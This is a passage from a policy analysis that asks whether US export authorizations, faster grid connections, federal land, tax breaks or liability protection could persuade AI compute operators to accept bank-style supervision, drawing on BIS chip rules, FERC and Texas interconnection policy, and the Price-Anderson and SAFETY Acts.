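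In July 2026 BIS went further and let UAE government agencies and a list of companies receive advanced chips without a license. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* names eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), as well as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which vote on Data Center VEU, have no formal role.

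The list does not require companies to report their customers or admit inspectors. Some of these companies may have privately agreed to do so, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. But an operator that can get onto this list has little reason to apply for Data Center VEU, which requires reports every six months and on-site reviews.

G42 and Core42 did get one unusual condition. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, and to keep it they must become US companies by then or apply again. If they become US companies, US officials would have more legal power over them, which could make later supervision easier. In explaining the policy, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) also mentions more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States, but it doesn't make investment a formal condition of approval.

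### A share of the revenue from China

For chip sales to China, the U.S. government asked for money in exchange for export licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold there. This was a bargain with chip sellers rather than compute operators. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet put the requirement into a regulation.

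In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. One condition was that an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States. The chips therefore had to enter the country, and the government could collect its share through a new 25 percent import tariff.

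This roundabout method makes sense because selling export licenses is legally difficult. The Constitution prohibits taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor guide to how much an exporter uses the harbor. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same problem, since it comes to $150 million on a $1 billion sale however little work it took to issue the license.

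The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, or that chips shipped from Taiwan are not exported from a state. The second argument seems better, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately prohibits any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application. A court might also ask whether the tariff is really a tax on exports, since the government makes these chips enter the country on their way to China. But the companies best placed to sue may not do so, because they wanted the licenses.

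Commerce has much clearer legal authority to inspect operators than to charge them. The same Act lets it inspect before granting a license and check after the goods arrive. The Act also exempts export control decisions from most of the administrative law that MetLife used to defeat its designation, so an operator would have few ways to challenge a new condition in court, apart from constitutional claims. But because of the ban on fees, Commerce probably couldn't make operators pay for their own examiners, as the OCC does with banks, so Congress would have to fund them.

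A license is also worth little if the sale doesn't go through. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell over 879,000 AI chips to China, according to export records that a House committee published in November. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped".

### The rules in late 2026

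Until November 2026, export controls covered the chips themselves but mostly did not restrict who could rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent it from a data center in another country.

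BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows this gap. An overseas data center now needs a license for advanced chips if it provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Online shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt.

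The rule also added a license requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

| Where the chips go | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| United States | No |
| Most US allies | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, but US-headquartered companies are exempt if the supplier files reports |
| UAE | Yes, but government agencies and listed companies are exempt |
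| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes |
| China | Yes; case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips |
| Overseas data centers above the threshold for Chinese customers | Yes, wherever they are |

To comply, operators abroad have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. This is one of the main jobs supporters of compute regulation want operators to do. BIS was able to require it without offering anything new in return because operators will need more chips from the same suppliers later. But the rule doesn't provide for examiners to check the work, and it doesn't appear to cover data centers inside the United States.

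### What the permission is worth

Data Center VEU mainly saves an operator time. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an operator wants to install chips that would earn $300 million a year after running costs, and will replace them four years from now no matter when they arrive. Each month of delay then costs it $25 million. If supervision costs $20 million a year, or $80 million over the four years, the time saved covers that cost only if ordinary licensing would take at least 3.2 months longer.

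| Time saved compared with an ordinary license | Value to operator ($ million) | Value minus supervision ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 150 | 70 |
| 4 months | 100 | 20 |
| 2 months | 50 | −30 |
| None | 0 | −80 |

An operator without special status can usually apply to the same agency, BIS, for an ordinary license. Under the VEU regulation, an applicant who is refused the status can still get one. The faster and more generous BIS is with ordinary licenses, the less supervision operators will accept in exchange for special status. If BIS would otherwise refuse the license altogether, the status is worth far more than the table shows.

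A chip export authorization is worth nothing to an operator with sites only in the United States, because that operator needs no export license. The same is true of an American operator whose foreign sites are all in Britain or Japan. Export law can still affect AI developers at home in other ways, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models did.

The largest American operators have more sites in restricted countries, but the government has already given them much of what it could have traded for supervision. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle can send chips to the UAE without a license, and they are exempt from the new requirement in the five added countries as long as their suppliers file reports. Easier access would now help them mainly in places such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It therefore does badly on the first of the five tests for the firms a supervisor would most want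 to examine, although it could still be worth a great deal to a Gulf or Southeast Asian operator.

Export authorizations partly meet the second test, whether the benefit continues. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so operators keep needing permission to buy more. But if BIS revokes an operator's authorization, the chips already installed still work. A bank that loses deposit insurance could lose its depositors within days, while an operator that has just finished a large purchase might not feel the loss for a year or two.

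The government can withdraw the benefit. BIS removed some companies from the General VEU list in December 2024. In August 2025 it announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China would lose the status at the end of the year, and it later gave them annual licenses for 2026 instead. BIS called the arrangement a loophole and did not accuse the plants of breaking their conditions. This is a problem for the bargain, because charter value encourages good behavior only if a firm that behaves well can expect to keep its charter. An operator that could lose its status through a change of policy has less reason to spend money protecting it.

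The permission is hard to get elsewhere, as the fourth test requires, but only because the government restricts the chips. Unlike deposit insurance, which gives a bank something it didn't have before, an export authorization removes an obstacle the government created. An operator's VEU conditions lapse for any chips that no longer need a license, so an agency that depended on this bargain would have a reason to keep controls tighter than national security required.

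Better chips from China's Huawei would weaken the bargain too, because operators abroad could buy them instead. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules. The warning is a little like the 1865 tax on state bank notes, since both discourage use of a substitute. But Congress could tax every bank in the country, while BIS would have to enforce its warning against foreign companies using foreign chips.

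Export authorizations do best on the fifth test, the connection to the risk. The US government restricts chip exports because a hostile government might use the chips, so it has good reason to ask who rents them and how well the operator protects the site. The connection is weaker if examiners also want to know whether an American customer is training a dangerous model. Investment in American data centers and a share of chip revenue have almost nothing to do with the risk, and a government that accepts them in return for an authorization may have to ask for less inspection.

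### Inspecting data centers in other countries

US officials have no general right to enter a building in another country, so Data Center VEU requires both the operator's agreement to on-site reviews and assurances from its government. That may not be enough in practice. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had approved General VEUs in China without a specific agreement with the Chinese government on how to inspect them.

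In October 2022, BIS announced a policy that puts pressure on uncooperative governments. If a government prevents an American check on a company for 60 days, the company can face extra restrictions, and after another 60 days it can go on a trade blacklist. The policy punishes a company for its government's actions, and it works only if the company still wants American goods. Friendly governments might also object to foreign officials reading their citizens' records, or ask to send their own inspectors to American data centers.

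Staffing is another limit. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in recent years, and they check all kinds of goods. They can count chips and look at locks and cameras, but examining how a cloud company verifies its customers would take different skills and much more time. The export program has nothing comparable to the OCC's full-time teams at the largest banks.

### One authorization for a whole company

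Supporters of this bargain could reply that a company with sites in many countries might accept supervision of all its data centers, including those in the United States, in exchange for one authorization that covered every country. The company probably runs its customer checks and security systems from a central office, so examining them there could be cheaper than visiting each site.

The universal tier of the AI Diffusion Rule came close to this. Its authorization was company-wide, and so were its limits on where an operator could put its computing power. But it didn't create examiners for American data centers. Commerce would also have to explain why permission to send chips to another country should depend on inspecting a data center in the United States. It could show a connection if, for example, staff at the foreign site could reach model weights stored in the United States.

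The authorization would also have to be worth more to the operator than supervision costs. In the earlier example, saving six months at one site was worth $150 million over four years. If company-wide supervision cost $100 million a year, or $400 million over the same period, the operator would need at least three such sites to come out ahead. The biggest cloud companies might well have had that many under the AI Diffusion Rule, but under the rules of late 2026, an American company needs a license in only a few places.

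To make the offer attractive again, the government would have to restore license requirements it has dropped, and the listed companies would resist. A smaller step would be to ask for more in exchange for the exemptions American operators already have. BIS is taking comments on its November rule until January 19, 2027. It could require US-headquartered operators in the five added countries to accept on-site reviews as well as reporting by their suppliers, which would give it at least a few examinations to learn from.

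## Could faster access to power, land and permits pay for supervision?

Every compute operator needs electricity, but not all of them need export authorizations. A large data center can wait years for a grid connection while billions of dollars are tied up, so a government that could shorten the wait would have something valuable to trade for supervision. But the federal government controls only part of the wait, and it already gives data centers a lot of other help without requiring them to accept examiners.

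### How a data center gets connected

PJM operates the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, where data centers are especially concentrated. Local utilities own the lines. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describes how PJM handles new demand.

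The company building the data center applies to the local utility, and utilities differ in what they require. Engineers then study whether the existing lines can carry the extra demand, what new equipment the network needs, and how long it will take to build. Often the utility adds the data center to the demand it already serves and studies it as part of its local plans. A request for new transmission service may instead join PJM's queue for new power plants, which has three rounds of study.

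Who pays for the upgrades depends on the route. A customer in PJM's queue pays for all the upgrades it makes necessary. If the utility builds them under its local plan, the cost goes into the transmission rates for its whole zone. If a utility spent $100 million on lines for one data center, which then accounted for a fifth of the zone's demand, the other customers could end up paying about $80 million. For larger regional projects, PJM generally divides half the cost by each area's demand and half by its estimated use of the new line.

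The number of requests causes much of the delay. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for 30 of those. In June 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests for more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 90 percent of it from data centers, according to Utility Dive. That is several times as much electricity as Texas has ever used at once, so developers can't be planning to build everything they have requested power for. Many companies told FERC that speculative and duplicate requests slow the studies for everyone else.

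### What a year is worth

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. As an illustration, we can use the lower total and assume the operator needs a 10 percent yearly return on its money. The cost of waiting a year then depends on how much the operator has already spent.

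| What the operator has paid for | Money tied up ($ billion) | Cost of a year's wait ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power equipment | 15 | 1.5 |
| Building, power equipment and chips | 50 | 5.0 |

A careful operator would put off buying the chips, so $1.5 billion is the safer estimate. An operator that already has them loses more than the table shows, because chips go out of date even when unused. If their useful life is five years, a year in storage wastes another $7 billion.

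Even $1.5 billion would pay for 15 years of supervision at $100 million a year, the cost assumed for a whole company in the export example. The benefit of an earlier connection therefore easily exceeds the cost of supervision, so it passes the first of the five tests.

But the government can offer supervised operators a shorter wait only where it can reduce the delay. It could hire more engineers to do the studies, which would help everyone. If the delay comes from a shortage of transformers, the government can move one operator up the list only by moving another down.

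### Power in exchange for flexibility

Texas set some of the clearest terms for new data centers in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It applies to customers that want more than 75 megawatts. An applicant must pay $100,000 for the connection study and disclose whether it controls the site, along with any similar project in Texas that might replace this one (Moore, 2025, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*). Most large customers that connect after 2025 must take part in forced power cuts. In an emergency, ERCOT, the grid operator, can also order a site with enough backup generators to run them or reduce its demand.

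The operator gets a connection in return, but not a faster one. A House committee's version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, came much closer to a bargain. It would have let a data center move up the queue if it brought enough generation to power itself, or if it promised for at least ten years to cut its demand when ERCOT told it to. A data center that broke the promise would have been fined. Moore's summary of the adopted law does not include this program.

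In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in Texas's grid connection queue. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. This may be the closest an American government has come to making access to electricity depend on information about the operator. But officials wanted to know who was behind each project, not who would rent the chips, and the audit did not set up regular inspections.

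The following month the Texas utility commission adopted connection rules softer than its March proposal, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The commission dropped a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that a customer can now fall two years behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity. Texas relaxed these terms while it was pausing new data center connections, so even a state with a long line of applicants may not demand strict terms.

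Other grid operators offer faster connections in exchange for flexibility. In June 2026 FERC approved a service from the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, that lets large customers connect before the network is ready to serve them at all times. The grid operator can interrupt their supply, and they have up to seven years to arrange firm supply. Large customers in the region must also provide ongoing data on their demand. An examiner might spot signs of a large training run in this data, but could not tell who was running it.

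In December 2025, FERC told the grid operator PJM to create a similar interim service for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Foley & Lardner expects the service to get them power faster (*FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that the data center could cut its demand rapidly in an emergency (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

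These terms all concern a site's electricity use or the project's finances and ownership, and none lets officials examine the computing done there.

### The federal rules in late 2026

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large customers. On June 18, 2026, FERC took the narrower step of ordering the regional grid operators it regulates to defend their existing rules or explain how they would fix them. It told PJM, one of those operators, that PJM's rules appeared unfair because they had no clear process for studying large customers, and suggested treating any new site of 50 megawatts or more as large. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) notes that the order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC left the national proceeding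 open for possible action in regions without such an operator.

Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

The grid operators filed their plans on November 16. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counts five sets of proposals. PJM proposed to study data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Others concentrated on flexible demand, requirements to bring new supply, and clearer costs. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the proposals by early December. If PJM can finish every study in a year, a government will have less time savings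 to offer in exchange for supervision.

### Federal land and special compute zones

The federal government has more freedom when it owns the land. In January 2025 President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for large AI data centers. The companies would pay the full cost and supply enough clean power for the site. They would also have to meet security standards that covered model weights and cooperate with government evaluations of the national security risks of models at the sites.

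The order was probably the closest the United States has come to providing sites in exchange for AI oversight. Its security standards applied to the compute operator, while its evaluations mainly concerned the AI developer. It fell well short of bank-style examination because it created no standing team of examiners.

President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before its terms could be tested, and issued another, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. A project can qualify for faster federal reviews if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. The new order does not require model evaluations or examiners in return. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites to offer, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

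A lease is still a promising way to require supervision. It can last for decades, give the landlord a right to inspect, and set penalties for refusing an inspection. The department could write such terms into its leases without regulating any data center on private land. But it has only a few sites, and an operator that disliked the terms could build on private land.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a broader trade in which the government would speed up permits for AI data centers and their power plants in "special compute zones", and companies would meet security requirements in return. Those requirements would help a supervisor worried about theft of model weights. They are not the same as examination, but somebody would have to check that companies met them, and the government could make that person an examiner.

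Quick permits would not be enough for a site that depended on the grid, because study delays could still hold it up. The Institute for Progress was itself among the groups that raised these delays with FERC. A zone would be worth far more if it came with a power supply, but the government would then also need utilities and states to cooperate.

### What operators already receive

More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption usually requires a company to invest at least $150 million and create a set number of jobs. The state legislature's auditors estimated that it saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023. It does not require companies to let anyone examine their customer checks or computer security.

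In the one-gigawatt example, an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax on $35 billion of chips would save the operator $2.1 billion. That is more than the value of connecting a year early, and the operator gets the exemption again when it replaces the chips.

A state could make the exemption depend on supervision. In some ways this would work better than a connection, because the exemption applies to each purchase and the state can withhold it from the next one. But states compete for these projects, and an operator could choose another state that offered the exemption without examiners.

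Federal tax breaks don't have this problem. A 2025 tax law lets a company deduct the full cost of its chips in the first year, a practice called bonus depreciation. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the operator in the example saves $7.35 billion at once. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, those savings would be worth about $1.2 billion less today, again assuming a 10 percent return.

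*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Senator Warner's office, proposes denying companies bonus depreciation for an AI data center unless the building has one of the top two ratings in LEED, a green building program. Operators would also have to report their energy and water use, and would face fines for false information. No examiner would inspect customer records or security, but the tax condition could work for supervision if Congress required a satisfactory examination instead of the green rating.

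The same framework includes a bill to suspend bonus depreciation for AI data centers for five years and spend the added revenue on workers. During the suspension, Congress couldn't use the tax break as a reward for accepting examiners. A third bill would require AI developers to submit their most advanced models for testing led by the National Security Agency before release, with no tax break in return.

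These existing benefits weaken any later offer because an operator keeps them even if it declines supervision. Congress could withdraw them and offer them back in exchange for supervision, but operators that have planned their investments around a tax break would fight its removal much harder than they would fight over a new benefit.

### Who could make the offer?

The Federal Power Act prohibits grid operators from giving customers undue preference or setting unreasonable differences in rates or service. Different treatment is lawful if there is a good reason, such as the strain a very large customer puts on the network. An examined data center and an unexamined one can put the same strain on the network, so FERC would probably struggle to justify connecting the examined one first unless Congress changed the law.

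PJM's experience suggests this could be difficult. *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to let data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. The condition in that plan at least concerned electricity, while a condition about model weights would be much further from FERC's usual work.

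The decision left power cuts for data centers largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). According to Douglas (2026) in *FERC Denies Plan That Would Shield Energy Customers*, the rejected plan would have protected regular customers who compete with data centers for energy.

It isn't clear that PJM can turn a data center away. Its independent market monitor wanted large customers to wait in a queue until there was enough supply and transmission to serve them, but FERC denied the monitor's complaint, according to RTO Insider. If PJM must eventually connect everyone, it can offer faster connection but can't credibly threaten to refuse it.

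In its June order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study interstate transmission service for large customers. It accepted that states control retail electricity sales and the siting and construction of data centers. Most of Texas is outside FERC's usual authority over power sales and transmission rates. So a bargain that relied on FERC would miss one of the busiest places to build data centers, and a bargain offered by one state would not bind operators in other states.

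The firm that needs the connection may not be the compute operator. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle operates the chips and OpenAI uses them. A supervisor would have to make sure that the developer's promise to admit examiners also bound Oracle, for example through the lease.

### Generating power on site

An operator that cannot get grid power soon enough can build its own power plant. In Texas, projects with no grid connection generally avoid ERCOT's process, though they may have to register with the state, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). xAI used gas turbines at its first data center in Memphis while it waited for more grid power.

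An operator that can generate its own power will give up less for a faster grid connection. Suppose power from its own turbines, including the cost of the turbines, costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. A one-gigawatt site running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so it would pay about $175 million extra each year. If the operator can start on time with its own power, connecting to the grid earlier saves it that $175 million, not the $1.5 billion in the first example.

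That could still cover the cost of supervision. But the government would have much less room to impose strict requirements, and operators with good access to gas would have the least reason to agree. On-site power isn't always available, because turbine makers have long backlogs and the plant needs an air pollution permit. A state could attach conditions to that permit too, but it would have trouble justifying a condition about customer records on air quality grounds.

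### After the power is on

An operator has received most of the benefit once its site is connected to the grid, but it would still have to pay for examiners every year. The only obvious punishment for refusing them would be to cut off the power. Officials would hesitate to idle a $50 billion facility that hospitals and banks might depend on, so operators might not believe the threat.

One solution is to hold back part of the benefit. Under Texas's first proposed rules, a customer had to post financial security and could get all of the remaining security back only after operating at its agreed demand for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A supervisor could similarly return a deposit in yearly installments, each after a satisfactory examination. If an operator deposited $200 million, the return of $40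 million would depend on each year's examination for five years. After that, the government would need another source of leverage.

PJM's utilities told FERC that many data centers use much less power when they open than they will after they expand. Each increase in power could depend on a good record with examiners. This would work well while an operator was still growing, but badly once it had finished building.

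Connected sites already have continuing duties to the grid. Texas has approved standards that require large users to stay online through brief electrical disturbances, because the grid can become unstable if many data centers disconnect at once. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports an industry representative's estimate that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, which is up to $1 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Large users have also argued that ERCOT lacks authority to regulate them. If operators dispute technical rules that protect the grid they depend on, they would very likely dispute an examination of their customer records.

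Officials could instead give examined data centers priority whenever power was short. Operators would keep that priority as long as they accepted examiners, and officials could withdraw it without disconnecting anyone. To earn 10 percent on $50 billion and replace its chips every five years, the example site has to make about $12 billion a year after running costs, or roughly $1.4 million an hour. At that rate, avoiding 40 hours of power cuts would be worth about $55 million.

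If supervision cost $20 million a year, priority for power would have to prevent about 15 hours of cuts a year to cover that cost. A site with good backup generators would lose much less in each cut, so priority might have to prevent far more hours of cuts there. Operators would value priority most where the grid was least reliable, so the government would make the bargain less attractive to them if it improved the grid.

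If ERCOT has to reduce demand by one gigawatt and spares the data center, it has to cut that gigawatt from other customers. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, one gigawatt is the demand of about 250,000 Texas homes at peak times. It would be hard to justify cutting off households' power to reward a cloud company for letting examiners read its files.

A fairer version would rank data centers only against one another, so that unexamined sites lost power first. Operators that declined supervision would then bear the burden, at least until the shortage was so severe that every data center had shut down. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* explains that Texas already exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities from its mandatory cuts. The Texas legislature could add an order of priority among data centers. In most other states, the ban on undue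 discrimination would again be a problem for any federally regulated version.

### Voters and data centers

Any deal that makes data centers easier to build now has to overcome local opposition. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

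These votes could make federal land more valuable, since operators will have fewer places to build. They could also make the land politically harder to offer, especially if the government seemed to be helping companies get around a local vote. Examiners who protect model weights would not address the complaints behind these votes.

Operators may have to spend part of what they gain from an early connection on addressing those complaints, and state and local officials will probably ask for their share first. If an operator gains $1.5 billion by connecting a year early but has to spend $1 billion on grid upgrades and lower local bills, only $500 million is left to offset the cost of supervision.

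## Could protection from lawsuits and state laws pay for supervision?

A compute operator could face lawsuits from people it has never dealt with if a customer's AI model caused a disaster. Congress could offer to limit that risk for operators that accepted examiners. Unlike a grid connection, the protection would cover every site in the country and would last as long as the law did. But for most harms, courts would probably rarely hold compute operators liable, so protection from those lawsuits would be worth little to them.

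### What could victims sue an operator for?

Suppose a company trains a model on rented chips, and a criminal uses the model to plan a cyberattack that shuts down several hospitals. The criminal probably can't pay for the damage, so victims would look for someone else to sue. The developer is the obvious defendant, but the owner of the chips may have more money.

The victims would most likely sue the operator for negligence. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of reasonable care and that its failure to meet that duty caused their injuries. American courts generally don't require a company to control someone else's behavior unless it has a special relationship with that person or with the victim. The operator could also argue that the developer's and the criminal's decisions caused the harm, rather than its own.

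A claim that the operator helped the criminal would also be hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in a nightclub attack in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the companies offered the same services to everyone and had no particular connection to the attack. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, so it doesn't control how state courts decide negligence claims. But a cloud company that rents chips on standard terms could defend itself in much the same way.

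Operators are more exposed to lawsuits when the failure is their own. If thieves copied a customer's model weights because the operator had left a server unprotected, the customer could sue for breach of contract, though cloud contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees. That limit wouldn't apply to other people the thieves later harmed with the model. After the 2019 theft of Capital One's data from Amazon's cloud, the bank's customers sued both companies. A federal judge let some of the claims against Amazon proceed before the case settled for $190 million.

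Recent lawsuits over AI harms have targeted developers. OpenAI faced one over a teenager's overdose death and another from the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents businesses that developed, modified or used AI from escaping blame by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. A company that only rents out chips does none of those things. Google and Meta, which build models as well as data centers, would gain far more than CoreWeave from protection from such lawsuits and laws, but mostly as developers.

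Supervision could increase an operator's liability. If examiners required an operator to learn who its customers were and what they were training, it would be harder for the operator to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm a customer caused. Banks have a similar problem when they report suspicious transactions, and since 1992 federal law has protected them from lawsuits by the customers they report. Compute operators would need similar protection if they had to report customers to the government. It would ease the burden of supervision, but operators would gain nothing from it if they were not supervised.

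### The cap on nuclear liability

The closest precedent for a larger shield is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a bad accident, and reactor manufacturers warned that they would not go ahead without protection. The Act required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance then available. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

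The industry has since replaced the government as the second source of money. The current amounts for large reactors, which took effect in 2023 and 2024, are as follows.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers, from premiums the operator has paid | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Every reactor owner, after an accident at any reactor | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
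| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, if claims and legal costs exceed the other layers | Up to 5 percent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Congress has promised to consider what else to do | No fixed amount |

The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion. Each owner pays into the industry pool only after an accident, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year per reactor, so one company's accident should not bankrupt the others.

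In return for the cap, operators give up many of their usual legal defenses after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurance also covers suppliers, and a single federal court can hear all the claims. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly paid the living expenses of families who had left the area. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, far below the cap.

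The liability cap seems to be worth little to an operating plant. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, because severe accidents are so unlikely. Each reactor's annual fee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects it, is roughly $5 million. The cap may be worth more than the estimate suggests, because the estimate predates the Fukushima disaster and a cautious investor would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. Even so, the cap probably isn't why plant owners accept inspections, since they can't operate without a license.

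The liability cap mattered more in 1957, when companies were deciding whether to enter the nuclear business. Compute operators are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without one. Congress could make a cap more valuable to them by first making them liable without proof of carelessness, as it did with reactors. The cap would then protect them from a large risk, but they would still be worse off than they are today, so they would not see it as a benefit.

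### Why the Supreme Court accepted the cap

An environmental group, a labor union and people living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. A district judge ruled it unconstitutional, finding that it could leave victims with too little compensation and that it encouraged carelessness by the industry. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

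Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which a court should uphold unless Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, which was a rational purpose. The $560 million figure was partly a guess, but Burger thought it was a reasonable one because a major accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to step in if the money ran out.

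Burger rejected the argument about carelessness for two reasons. The cap did not change the safety review that a plant had to pass to get a license, and a utility that had an accident would probably lose its own expensive plant. The first reason would apply to a compute operator only if examiners had real power to require better security. The second applies poorly, because thieves who copy model weights leave the data center intact.

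The plaintiffs also argued that Congress could not take away their right to sue without giving them a fair substitute. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute, because it found that Price-Anderson had provided one by guaranteeing funds and making claims easier. The government could not use that defense for a law that shielded AI companies without a fund, although courts usually give Congress a lot of freedom to change liability rules.

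### Protection that a firm has to earn

Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a firm can get liability protection by submitting an anti-terrorism product or service to the Department of Homeland Security for review. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies worried that victims of a future attack would sue them if their security products failed to stop it. The department can approve products and services at two levels.

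"Designation" limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, rules out punitive damages, and protects the seller's customers from being sued over the product. "Certification" requires a closer review and adds a presumption that the seller is not liable. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave information to the department.

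The Act is closer to a charter bargain than Price-Anderson is, because a firm chooses to apply and gets protection in return for letting officials examine its product. The Act covers services as well as equipment, and the Department of Homeland Security has approved security programs at stadiums and some cybersecurity products. A compute operator could perhaps apply today for its data center security system. But the protection applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred, so it would not cover an ordinary theft of model weights.

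The Act also gives the government little continuing leverage over companies. Approvals usually last five to eight years, and products sold during that time stay protected after the approval expires. Courts have barely tested the law. After a gunman attacked a concert beside its Las Vegas hotel in 2017, MGM Resorts claimed protection under the Act because its security contractor had an approval. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, so no court decided whether the Act applied.

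### Safe harbors for AI developers

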